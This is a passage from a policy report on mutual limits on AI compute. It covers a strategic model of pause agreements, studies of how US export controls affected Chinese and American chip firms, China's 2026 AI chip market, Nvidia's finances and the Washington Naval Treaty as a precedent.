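Equal compute therefore makes it harder for one state to dominate the other but leaves both with less time to stop an attempt. Organski's theory also links parity with danger, though for a different reason. In Gan's model, the policies that lengthen the window hold the follower back. Slowing its research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the diffusion of knowledge adds 2.9 months. A hegemon could use these results to argue that export controls and secrecy contribute to peace.

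But the leader's dominance can also destroy the agreement. If the leader expects to hold 60% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, and the last workable date for the agreement moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9. A leader with a large lead in compute would probably expect such a share. Gan varies compute and control separately, so the model does not show which effect would be stronger.

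Equality in safety research does help. If the agreement commits the follower to do as much of it as the leader, both gain more from complying, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

Some of the model's assumptions favour the idea that agreements expire. The model treats it as a strategic defeat for the leader if a follower overtakes it at the frozen frontier. Yet even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the full 36-month pause before restarting, the leader would still reach capability 1 first, because the follower's research is much slower once it has nobody to learn from. Being overtaken would therefore be a defeat only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps for an attack.

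The risks might also be much greater than those assumed in the payoffs. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan finds that at that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than race in response to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

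The calibration may also make the follower too weak to represent China. The follower does its own research at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, but by Epoch AI's estimates, China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. Using a seventh in Gan's equations, with the same six-month lag and initial speed, cuts the starting window to about 8.0 months and moves the last workable date to about month 4. This calculation assumes that China would turn its compute into research as effectively as the United States does, but China may be less effective.

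### If total compute stops growing too

In Gan's pause, research into more capable AI stops but data centres keep adding chips. A treaty could also freeze total compute. Gan does not analyse this case, so the figures below for frozen compute are inferences from the published equations, as is the whole row for a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute. Freezing compute sets γ to zero in the follower's equation, so a state that cheats has the same research capacity whenever it starts.

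| Follower's compute, relative to the leader's | Window at the start, compute growing | Last workable month, compute growing | Window throughout, compute frozen | Agreement workable, compute frozen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (Gan's main case) | 12.0 months | 18.9 | About 15 months | Yes |
| One-seventh | 8.0 months | About 4 | About 9.8 months | Yes |
| Equal, with no diffusion | 4.4 months | Never | About 5.1 months | No |

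In the first two cases, the freeze keeps the agreement from expiring, because the window no longer shrinks below 6.89 months. An agreement between states with equal compute would still fail unless monitoring became about a quarter cheaper. At half the assumed cost, these states could cooperate for only about five months if compute kept growing, but for as long as a freeze lasted. States with equal compute could therefore keep a stable agreement if inspections were cheap and compute was frozen.

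A cap on the number of chips would not make an agreement last indefinitely, because chips keep getting faster. At the recent rate of 62% a year, an agreement with the follower that has a seventh of the leader's compute would last about 19 months. To prevent faster chips from shortening the agreement, the treaty would have to cap FLOP/s, which would remove most of the reward for designing them.

Even under that cap, better algorithms could make the response window shrink again. Algorithmic progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite would help a cheating state as much as tripling its chips every year. In Gan's model compute quadruples each year, so if algorithms improved at the rate Scher and colleagues cite during a freeze, the window would shrink almost as quickly as it does without one. A secret stockpile of chips would also shorten the window, especially for a follower with little declared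 compute, because even a modest number of extra chips could multiply the speed of its research.

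## Studies of firms cut off from foreign technology

A state that cannot buy foreign chips may learn to make its own, which would upset the balance that strategic models predict. Economists have looked for this effect in Chinese firms that lost access to American technology, mostly using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in an outcome, such as research spending, at firms affected by the restrictions with the change over the same period at similar unaffected firms. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the restrictions.

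### Restrictions on products

In June 2007 the United States began to require export licences for certain goods if the seller knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would use them for military purposes. The draft rule covered 77 categories of product, but officials removed 18 after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data on roughly 10,000 Chinese manufacturers from 2000 to 2013. It compares firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only products removed from the draft.

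Affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign sellers filled only part of the gap. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Patents in the same fields as the controlled products rose most, by 65.1%, but patents in other fields also rose, by 41.6%, so the firms did more than reinvent the goods they had lost. The number of applications that the Chinese patent office later granted also rose. This makes simple copying an unlikely explanation, because the office is supposed to reject applications that duplicate foreign technology.

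Some of these results depend on the method used. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A third method, which needed complete data for every firm and so used a much smaller sample, gave a significant increase in spending but not in total patents. Patents related to the controlled products rose significantly under all three methods.

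Officials dropped some products because China could easily buy them elsewhere, so the products that stayed controlled were probably harder to replace. The firms that used them may therefore have been more advanced than the comparison firms. But the two groups' patenting followed similar trends before 2007, which makes it less likely that the affected firms' patenting would have grown faster even without the controls.

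### Restrictions on firms

Since 2018 the United States has relied heavily on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The government has since added an average of about 140 Chinese firms a year, compared with at most 25 in any earlier year. For most of these firms, officials refuse licences by default.

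Economists who study the listed firms disagree about whether listing reduces or increases innovation. In *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found that listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%. The fall was 14.0% when they gave more weight to often-cited patents, so quality fell too. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such ties filed more patents than before, apparently because more of them filed at least one in a given year.

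Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in research spending. They also offer a reason why several earlier studies had reported an increase. Those studies measured research as a share of a firm's assets, and Hayakawa and Yang found that assets fell by about 6% after listing. A firm that spends 10 million yuan on research and owns 100 million in assets has a ratio of 10%. If its assets fall to 94 million, the ratio rises to 10.6% although the firm spends nothing extra. (The fall in assets was itself not significant when they used a different estimator.)

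Two other studies did find increases in research and patents. In an early draft of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) estimated that listed firms raised their yearly research spending by 195 million to 248 million yuan, roughly a third of their average, and filed more patents. In *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025) also found increases in both, mainly at firms that faced strong competition.

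*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that being put on a U.S. export control list cut firms' revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33% on average over five years. The loss of revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth. Measures of solvency barely changed, but the sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, so it leaves out any that failed quickly. The data also do not show whether firms moved business to new companies that were not on the list. If they did, the true losses would be smaller.

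| Study | Firms on the Entity List | Comparison group | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Firms with regular patenting, from 182 that they identified | Unlisted firms in the same sector with similar patent histories | Listings from 2013 to 2019 | Fewer and less-cited patents |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturing and information technology firms | One similar unlisted firm for each listed one | 2015 to 2022 | No significant change in research spending |
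| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | 46 publicly traded firms | Other publicly traded firms | Listings up to 2023 | More research and patents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Publicly traded firms | Other publicly traded firms | 2017 to 2022 | More research and patents |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 public and private firms | Unlisted firms in the same industries | 2012 to 2024 | Much lower revenue, assets and employment |

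### Why the studies disagree

The two American policies affected firms very differently. The 2007 rule cut firms off from particular products but let them buy everything else, and their sales fell by only 3.4%. Listing a firm restricts nearly everything it buys from the United States, and may also scare off customers and research partners. Both policies give firms a reason to replace what they can no longer buy, but a firm that loses half its revenue has much less money to try than a firm that loses one input.

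Subsidies can replace some of the lost revenue. Hayakawa and Yang found that government support for listed firms rose by about 23%, with the increase going to those under the strictest licensing policy. If research followed revenue with an elasticity of 0.5, the middle value in the earlier calculations, a 58% fall in revenue would cut research by 35%, but Hayakawa and Yang found no fall in research. Subsidies may explain part of the difference. The choice of firms may also explain part of it, because the listed firms in their sample had no significant loss of income.

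The results also depend on how long after the restriction they are measured. The study of the 2007 rule follows firms for six years afterwards, and the increase in patenting grew over that time. Hayakawa and Yang mostly measure the first year after listing, when a firm may still be using up its stockpiles. Firms with some chance of getting a licence did build up inventories. In the World Bank study, however, the decline in high-technology patents became larger two years after listing.

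Recent controls also cover technology that is harder to replace. A Chinese manufacturer in 2008 could catch up by learning to make goods that foreign firms had made for years, whereas a chip designer in 2026 has to replace some of the most complex products in the world. None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 restrictions on AI chips, and studies of publicly traded firms omit the most important firm, Huawei, which is not publicly traded. Huawei reported research spending of 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the year before the United States added it to the Entity List, and 161.5 billion in 2022. We cannot tell from these figures what Huawei would have spent had it not been listed, and its spending had been rising just as steeply before.

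Researchers disagree partly because they count different things. A firm can respond to sanctions by filing many minor patents, which would look like success in a simple count. The World Bank's adjustment for citations is therefore valuable, though recent patents have had little time to be cited. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found a strong increase in "invention patents", the Chinese category with the highest standard of novelty, but did not adjust for citations.

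The comparison groups may explain more. In Liu, Ruan and Zheng's data, sanctioned firms spent more than three times as much on research as other publicly traded firms. If such firms were already growing faster, a simple comparison would overstate the sanctions' effect on growth. Hayakawa and Yang tried to avoid this problem by matching firms, but they found no significant effect before matching either. The contrast with Zhang and colleagues, who studied similar firms over similar years, therefore remains unexplained.

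Matching has its own weakness, because sanctions also affect unlisted firms. Liu, Ruan and Zheng identified 491 publicly traded firms that imported the same kinds of American goods as the listed ones. These firms also raised their research spending and patenting, perhaps because they feared being listed next or saw a chance to take a rival's customers. If sanctions lead unlisted firms in the comparison group to do more research, the study will understate the effect on listed firms. Hayakawa and Yang's finding of no change could therefore hide an increase in both groups.

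Restricting products probably encourages innovation at the firms that used them. The evidence on listing firms is too mixed to support a general claim, though listing seems likely to hurt those that relied on American partners.

### The firms that supply the substitutes

When Chinese firms lose American suppliers, they may buy from Chinese ones instead. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese firms selling the kinds of goods covered by the 2007 rule increased their patenting in those fields by 361%, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 patents per supplier per year, which implies a rise from about one patent a year for every 50 suppliers to one for every 11. Their patenting in other fields did not rise significantly. The data on who supplied whom date from 2014, so some of these firms may have become suppliers only because of the rule.

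Investors expect suppliers to benefit as well. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that over the eleven trading days around each announcement that a firm would join the Entity List, shares in its Chinese suppliers rose by 3.5% on average, while shares in its American suppliers fell. But the Chinese suppliers then filed fewer patents, while other firms in their industries filed more. The researchers suggest that the suppliers had less need to innovate once their foreign competitors were gone. As in Arrow's replacement effect, a supplier that already has a captive customer gains little from a better product, whereas an outsider could win the whole contract.

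The World Bank study shows a similar pattern across fields of technology. Patenting rose modestly in fields that sanctioned fields draw on and fell in fields that build on sanctioned ones. Denying access to a technology therefore seems to encourage innovation one step up the supply chain and discourage it one step down. For AI chips, one step up is memory and manufacturing equipment, and one step down is the companies that train and run models.

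### China's AI chips in 2026

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the Associated Press interviewed for *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Huang opposes the controls and has an interest in making the loss look large, but other figures also point to a steep fall. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives estimates from IDC, a market research firm, for the first half of the year:

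| Supplier | Share of AI chips shipped in China |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| All others | 19% |

The five named Chinese suppliers together had 47%. IDC tracks six more, so the full domestic share was probably above half. In July, Li (2026) also put it above half in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

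Chinese chipmakers have not replaced everything that Nvidia used to sell. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in the half-year, about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, an increase of no more than 270,000. Smaller suppliers made up some of the difference, but Chinese chips are often slower than the ones they replace. If all of Huawei's chips were Ascend 910Cs, which are about three-quarters as fast as an H100, and all of Nvidia's were H200s, which match the H100's speed, Nvidia would have supplied 58% more compute than Huawei while shipping only 19% more chips. The real ratio is unknown because IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included the far faster B200 and B300, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

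American controls are not the only cause of the shift. By the time Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China, Beijing was already encouraging companies to use domestic chips. Huawei might also have built a large chip business even if China had kept free access to Nvidia's products, and there is no comparison group to test this. Still, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent and more unified, even as they limited access to the best technology in the short term.

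Huawei now has more customers than it can supply. Its 910C had sold out by August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*), and domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company yet made it in volume. Huawei sells chips with own-brand memory but has not revealed who manufactures it.

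The shortage has pushed prices up. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its new Ascend 950DT card in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Any Chinese firm that learns to make the missing memory stands to earn large profits at these prices. Patenting after 2007 grew most among suppliers of this kind.

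By switching to domestic chips, China has reduced its dependence on Nvidia much faster than it has closed the gap in compute. Huawei was on course to produce only about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. But Liu and colleagues suggest that innovation in a sanctioned country may erode the leading state's leverage, and a threat to cut off Nvidia's chips is weaker when they make up a third of the Chinese market instead of nearly all of it. The United States and its allies retain more leverage over memory and chipmaking equipment, where China has fewer substitutes.

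### Substitutes under a mutual limit

Export controls shut out foreign sellers but leave Chinese buyers free to buy domestic chips, so they affect Huawei much like a very high tariff on its strongest competitor. A mutual limit on total compute would restrict the buyers too.

IDC's figures imply that China buys about 4 million AI chips a year. If a treaty froze the country's stock, owners would buy only replacements. Assuming the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example for the world, they would need about 100,000 chips in the first year and an average of 1.3 million a year in the long run. The five largest Chinese suppliers already sell about 1.9 million a year in competition with Nvidia, so they would sell fewer under the treaty even if they won every order.

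The effect on Huawei also depends on whether the limit is set in chips or in FLOP/s. A cap on the number of chips would make Huawei's slower products less attractive than they are now, assuming that China could import better ones. A cap in FLOP/s would hurt Huawei less, because a slower chip would use less of the allowance.

A lagging state below its compute ceiling would still want some new chips, but its chipmakers would have to compete with the leader's surplus. Second-hand American chips might hold back China's young chip industry more than export controls have.

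A mutual limit would still leave states one reason to develop substitutes. A state that imports all its replacement chips is vulnerable to an embargo, and any state might fear that the treaty will collapse. Beijing could keep subsidising chipmakers as insurance, even if they had few customers, much as it supported firms on the Entity List. To weaken this motive, which denying access to chips strengthens, the treaty would have to guarantee that each member could get replacement chips up to its ceiling.

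The harm that some listed firms suffered also does not apply directly to a mutual limit. In the World Bank study, patenting fell at firms that had worked with American inventors. A mutual limit could allow such partnerships, unless it also restricted research, as MIRI's draft would. A lagging state might therefore face less pressure to invent its own chips but regain access to foreign expertise.

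An increase in Chinese patenting is also weak evidence of progress at the frontier. Most of the firms in these studies were trying to replace other companies' existing products. Huawei can learn a great deal from Nvidia's existing chips, but Nvidia has no such model to follow. If a limit reduced Nvidia's sales, the best chips in the world could improve more slowly even while Chinese firms were catching up.

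## Studies of chipmakers that lost a foreign market

American technology companies have been losing Chinese customers to export controls for more than a decade. If lower sales lead to less research, these companies should have done less research than they otherwise would have. Economists have measured the lost business fairly well, but few have measured the effect on research, and the AI boom makes much of the effect since 2022 hard to see.

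### Suppliers to listed companies

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American firms whose Chinese customers the US government had put on its control lists. These include the Entity List and separate lists of military users and of organisations that officials could not vet. The study compared these firms with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison runs from three years before a listing to three years after.

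Investors reacted within days. Over the 20 trading days after a listing, the supplier's shares fell by 2.5% more than general market movements would explain. That is $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. According to the latest version of the study, from February 2025, the suppliers' accounts then worsened too:

| Outcome | Change at affected suppliers |
|---|---|
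| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Earnings before interest and tax | Down by 25% of their average |
| Cash flow | Down by 20% of its average |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

Banks also cut their term loans to these firms and charged them higher interest margins. A follow-up study, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds sold shares in companies that exported to China.

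The suppliers lost more business than the law required. They ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often than the comparison firms did, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would be listed next or would resell goods to a listed company. Three years later, the suppliers had not made up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries. Chinese companies had been only about 9% of their customers on average, which may be why revenue did not fall further.

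The way the study selected suppliers could exaggerate the damage. Officials sometimes listed a customer several times under different names. In those cases, Crosignani and colleagues kept a supplier in the main analysis of accounts only if the first listing caused the steepest fall in its share price. This removed 17 of the 156 cases, possibly some of the least affected. When they put those cases back, the results were similar but less precise.

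The study's main outcomes do not include research spending, and its other results give mixed evidence on whether the firms cut it. Capital spending held steady, which the economists take as a sign that the firms' long-term prospects had not changed much. Earnings fell by a larger proportion than revenue, so the firms did not cut their costs as fast as their sales shrank, and they may have protected research spending. But they did cut jobs, and engineers' salaries make up a large part of a chip designer's research budget.

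The $130 billion in losses comes from 250 events between 2010 and 2022, and the suppliers include makers of industrial machinery. The study therefore shows what usually happens to a supplier when the government blacklists its customer, not what the AI chip controls did to Nvidia. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, by Gupta, Borges and Palazzi, wrongly attributes the losses to the October 2022 restrictions on chips.

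### Whether research fell

Two studies of the Entity List measured innovation at American suppliers, and both found that it declined. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used difference-in-differences on matched firms. Liu, Ruan and Zheng followed 160 publicly traded American suppliers, using measures such as patents, citations and the estimated market value of each patent. The suppliers' shares fell by 2.9% around the announcements, close to the New York Fed's figure. Both studies also found more innovation at the listed Chinese firms, so the controls seem to have moved some innovation from the United States to China.

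In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher compared only chip companies and got very different results. He sorted the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of leading chip firms, by what their managers had told investors about the effect of controls. He then compared their total research spending in the two years before and the two years after each restriction.

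Schumacher found that research spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Patent filings rose by 21% at the affected companies and 12% at the others. After the October 2022 controls, the affected companies raised research spending by 68% and the others by 27%. Schumacher could not compare patents for 2022 because patent offices publish applications only after about 18 months. He also searched the companies' calls with investors after the 2019 listing and found no manager who reported that the controls had reduced innovation.

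Schumacher offers four explanations for the surprising result. Most of the companies that lost Chinese sales in 2022 sold to AI data centres, where demand was growing fastest. Governments were subsidising the chip industry at the same time. The companies also kept their most demanding customers and suppliers, such as American cloud providers and TSMC. Finally, their large market shares and profits helped them absorb a loss.

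The first explanation alone makes the comparison almost useless as a test of the controls. Chinese buyers wanted AI chips for the same reason everyone else did, so the companies most exposed to the controls were also the most exposed to the boom. If an affected company lost 8.6% of its revenue, as those in the New York Fed study did, an elasticity of 0.5 would imply a cut in research of about 4%. Nobody could detect a cut that small in a group whose spending rose 41 percentage points more than the other group's.

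The sample may also be biased, because Schumacher chose companies that were in the index in September 2024, and a chipmaker that the controls had badly damaged might already have dropped out. The two-year period may be too short, since the French exporters that Aghion and colleagues studied took two to five years to change their patenting after demand changed. Still, the comparison shows that losing part of a foreign market did not stop these companies from raising their research budgets quickly while another market was booming.

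### A simulation of losing all of China

The controls since 2022 have covered only some chips. *Decoupling Risks*, a November 2025 simulation by the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), estimates what would happen if American chipmakers could sell nothing in China.

The calculation is short. Chipmakers worldwide sold $630.5 billion of chips in 2024. Chinese buyers took 24% of them, and American firms supplied 50.7% of what China bought:

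630.5 × 0.24 × 0.507 ≈ $77 billion in lost sales in the first year

American chipmakers spend 17.7% of their revenue on research. ITIF applies the same percentage to the lost sales:

77 × 0.177 ≈ $14 billion less research

Losing the whole Chinese market would cut the industry's research budget by 24%, from $56 billion to about $43 billion. Losing half of that market would cut the budget by half as much, and losing only listed customers, which ITIF assumes are a tenth of the market, would cut it by about $1.4 billion.

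The fall in research is therefore an assumption. Fixing research as a share of revenue is the same as assuming an elasticity of exactly 1. With the range of 0.25 to 1.5 that Filson and colleagues give for medicines, the same loss of sales would reduce research by $4 billion to $19 billion. ITIF calls its assumption conservative because it expects companies to cut research by a larger percentage than their revenue falls. It cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that decoupling would cut research by 30%.

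ITIF also assumes that foreign rivals pick up every dollar of the lost sales, in proportion to their existing shares of the world market for each type of chip:

| Rivals' home | Sales gained in the first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $20.6 billion |
| European Union | $15.3 billion |
| Taiwan | $14.1 billion |
| Japan | $12.3 billion |
| Mainland China | $9.1 billion |
| Others | $5.3 billion |

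ITIF's model gives Chinese chipmakers only 12% of the sales that American firms lose, which seems too little given China's rapid switch to domestic AI chips. The model also assumes that American firms supply half of every type of chip China buys, though ITIF acknowledges that the real share varies by type. This assumption produces a $20 billion loss in memory sales for American firms, although the same model gives four-fifths of those sales to South Korean firms, which are much stronger in memory.

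A more important assumption is that American chipmakers find no other buyers for their unsold chips. This fits the suppliers in the New York Fed study, who found no replacement customers, but not the AI chip market of 2026, where buyers were competing for supply.

American research spending would fall, but the world total would stay the same if the rivals spent 17.7% of their extra $77 billion on research. ITIF expects them to reinvest at least some of it, and warns that they would catch up with American firms.

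*Collateral Damage* describes how losing a foreign market could lead to a "death spiral". A chipmaker has to spend heavily on designs and factories before it sells anything, so lower sales raise the cost of each chip. The company becomes less competitive, sells even less and has less to spend on research. The paper presents this as a worst case, and some of its evidence suggests the spiral had not begun. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell only from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, perhaps because Chinese firms bought more of the older machines that remained legal.

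The sources of these estimates have different interests. ITIF wants the government to keep controls on chips to a minimum, and much of its data comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers. ITIF (2019) warned that broad controls on emerging technologies could cost American firms $14 billion to $56 billion in exports over five years. CSIS has published both the warning about a death spiral and Schumacher's more reassuring comparison. Schumacher cautions against using his results to justify wider controls. Technology companies donate to both think tanks. The New York Fed's economists have no such sponsors, but their study doesn't answer the question about research.

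### Lost ideas and lost sales

A company cut off from a foreign country may lose ideas as well as customers. For example, Chinese engineers might have shown an American supplier how its product failed, or published research its designers could use. If a supplier's patents fall after its customer is added to an export-control list, the fall could reflect the loss of either ideas or customers.

Esposito (2026), in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, models the loss of ideas while holding sales constant. He starts with 360,419 papers funded by the US National Science Foundation and follows citations from each one through later papers until he reaches a patent. The typical chain has three steps, for example from an American paper to a German one, then to a Japanese one and finally to an American patent. American researchers wrote 83% of the papers that began these chains and American inventors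 produced about 62% of the patents that ended them, but foreign researchers wrote 56% of the papers in between.

The model then deletes some of the citations between American and foreign patents. If this breaks a chain of citations, the model reconnects the chain to a patent by the shortest remaining route, or removes the chain if no route remains.

| Cross-border citations deleted | Chains ending in American patents | Chains per American paper along the way |
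|---|---|---|
| 50% | Down 11% | Down 9% |
| 100% | Down 16% | Down 50% |

If every link were gone, American inventors would still complete most of the chains, but American scientists would have to do all the intermediate research themselves. Complete isolation would do more harm to chains already under way. Among papers likely to lead to a future patent, 39% fewer would reach American patents. The loss would be 36% at Intel and 64% at Micron, the American memory maker.

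These figures are rough. A citation does not prove that the later work needed the earlier one, and isolated scientists would probably rediscover some of the missing ideas. But citations also don't capture what people learn by working together. In the model, the United States is also cut off from every country, not just China.

Still, the results suggest that a government should treat trade in chips and the exchange of research separately. If a mutual cap on compute reduced chip sales but left scientists free to collaborate, none of the losses Esposito describes would follow. MIRI's draft would restrict both chip sales and research on better chips, so companies would lose customers and ideas.

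### Nvidia during the boom

Nvidia has lost more Chinese business than any other chipmaker in these debates, and it has also gained the most from the AI boom. Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended in October 2026 show how completely the boom outweighed the loss:

| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion | Up 103% |
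| Operating expenses | $5.8 billion | $9.2 billion | Up 57% |
| Operating income | $36.0 billion | $77.5 billion | Up 115% |

Operating expenses include research along with sales and administration, so they set an upper limit on research spending.

China contributed very little to these totals. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, brought in about $50 million in the earlier quarter, according to a summary of *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter after October 2026, assuming none from data-centre computing products in China. This is hard to reconcile with IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Direct sales may have stopped since then, or IDC may include chips that reached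 China through other countries.

Nobody knows how much China would have bought from Nvidia without the controls. A plausible range is 10% to 24% of Nvidia's revenue, because China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and buys 24% of the world's chips of all kinds. In the latest quarter, a 10% share would have added $13 billion to Nvidia's revenue, and a 24% share would have added $37 billion. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by $59 billion in a year, which is more than either amount.

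Even $13 billion may overstate what the controls cost Nvidia. If chip production was the main limit on new compute in 2026, as CNAS reports, Nvidia could have sold chips to Chinese customers only by selling fewer to others. In that case, the controls would have changed who received the chips but cost Nvidia almost nothing.

Nvidia's operating expenses rose by 57% while its revenue rose by 103%, which implies an elasticity of expenses with respect to revenue of about 0.64 (about 0.70 using figures for the whole of fiscal 2026). If the Chinese sales really were lost, an elasticity of 0.64 means the missing revenue would have reduced expenses by 6% to 16%. Without the controls, expenses would have grown by 68% to 87%. Someone who looked only at the accounts would see research expanding rapidly and might conclude that the controls had done no harm.

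The calculation treats a correlation during a boom as causal, so it shows only how large a loss the boom could hide, and the real effect might be zero.

The death spiral also describes Nvidia poorly. In the latest quarter, Nvidia paid shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share purchases, about three times its operating expenses. It could have funded far more research if it had thought that worthwhile. For a company this profitable, lost sales matter mainly because they reduce the profit from a better chip, not because they leave too little money to design one. A smaller chipmaker that depends on bank loans could run short of money much sooner.

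### When no other buyer can step in

A mutual freeze on the world's stock of compute would end growth in every chip market at once. American cloud companies, whose purchases have more than made up for Nvidia's lost sales in China, would be among the first to reach their limits.

In the earlier freeze example, yearly sales drop from 60 units of compute to 1.5, then recover to a long-run average of 20. Suppose Nvidia's data-centre revenue ($107.6 billion in the latest quarter) fell in the same proportions, while its other revenue stayed at $8.2 billion and its gross margin at 74.8%.

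| | Revenue per quarter | Gross profit per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze | $115.8 billion | $86.6 billion |
| First year | $10.9 billion | $8.1 billion |
| Second year | $15.0 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Third year | $25.4 billion | $19.0 billion |
| Long-run average | $44.1 billion | $33.0 billion |

In the first year, Nvidia's gross profit would not quite cover its current operating expenses of $9.2 billion. It could easily pay the difference by buying back fewer shares. Its supply commitments are a greater danger. They had reached $390 billion by October 2026, about five times its operating income for the quarter. A freeze that began without warning could leave Nvidia owing its suppliers for parts it could no longer sell. A treaty that was phased in would give companies time to reduce their orders.

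After the first year, Nvidia could afford its present research budget but would have much less reason to spend it, because its long-run revenue would be 62% below the current level. With the elasticity of 0.64, research spending would fall by 46%, though an elasticity measured in a boom may not hold in a slump. Owners might also pay much more for each replacement chip, which would make the fall smaller.

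In ITIF's simulation of export controls, every dollar an American company loses goes to a foreign rival that can spend it on research. Under a freeze, those rivals would lose sales too. No chipmaker would need to fear that a competitor with a larger market would overtake it, so the death spiral would be less likely, but research could decline across the industry.

Clear rules might avoid some of the damage reported in the New York Fed study. American suppliers dropped lawful Chinese customers partly because they could not predict which companies the government would list next. If a treaty gave each state a published allowance, a chipmaker could sell up to that allowance without the same fear.

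The growth in research spending since 2022 is a fairly encouraging precedent for a limit on the size of training runs, which would leave most demand for chips in place. It gives little reason to expect the same under a cap on total compute, because the companies in Schumacher's comparison were selling during a boom that such a cap would end.

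## Historical cases: warships, supercomputers and ozone-depleting chemicals

No state has capped its own AI compute, but governments limited other advanced technologies long enough ago for the results to be known. In 1922 the five leading naval powers agreed to cap their battleship fleets, and in 1987 industrial countries agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Those limits were mutual, whereas American controls on supercomputer exports in the 1990s denied the technology to other countries. The export controls are still the closest precedent for a rule written in units of computing speed.

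### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers). In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised a conference in Washington by naming the ships each country should give up. His proposals came to 846,000 tons for the United States, 583,000 for Britain and 449,000 for Japan, according to the disarmament blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). In the final treaty, the three countries agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships (Maurer and Maurer, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, 2023).

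France and Italy joined too. The text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), gave each navy an allowance in tons:

| | United States and Britain (each) | Japan | France and Italy (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 |

The three largest navies had allowances in the ratio 5:5:3. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Most carriers were limited to 27,000 tons. Other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a country could build as many of them as it liked. Apart from a few listed exceptions, no country could start a new capital ship for ten years. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*,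 extended this pause through 1936.

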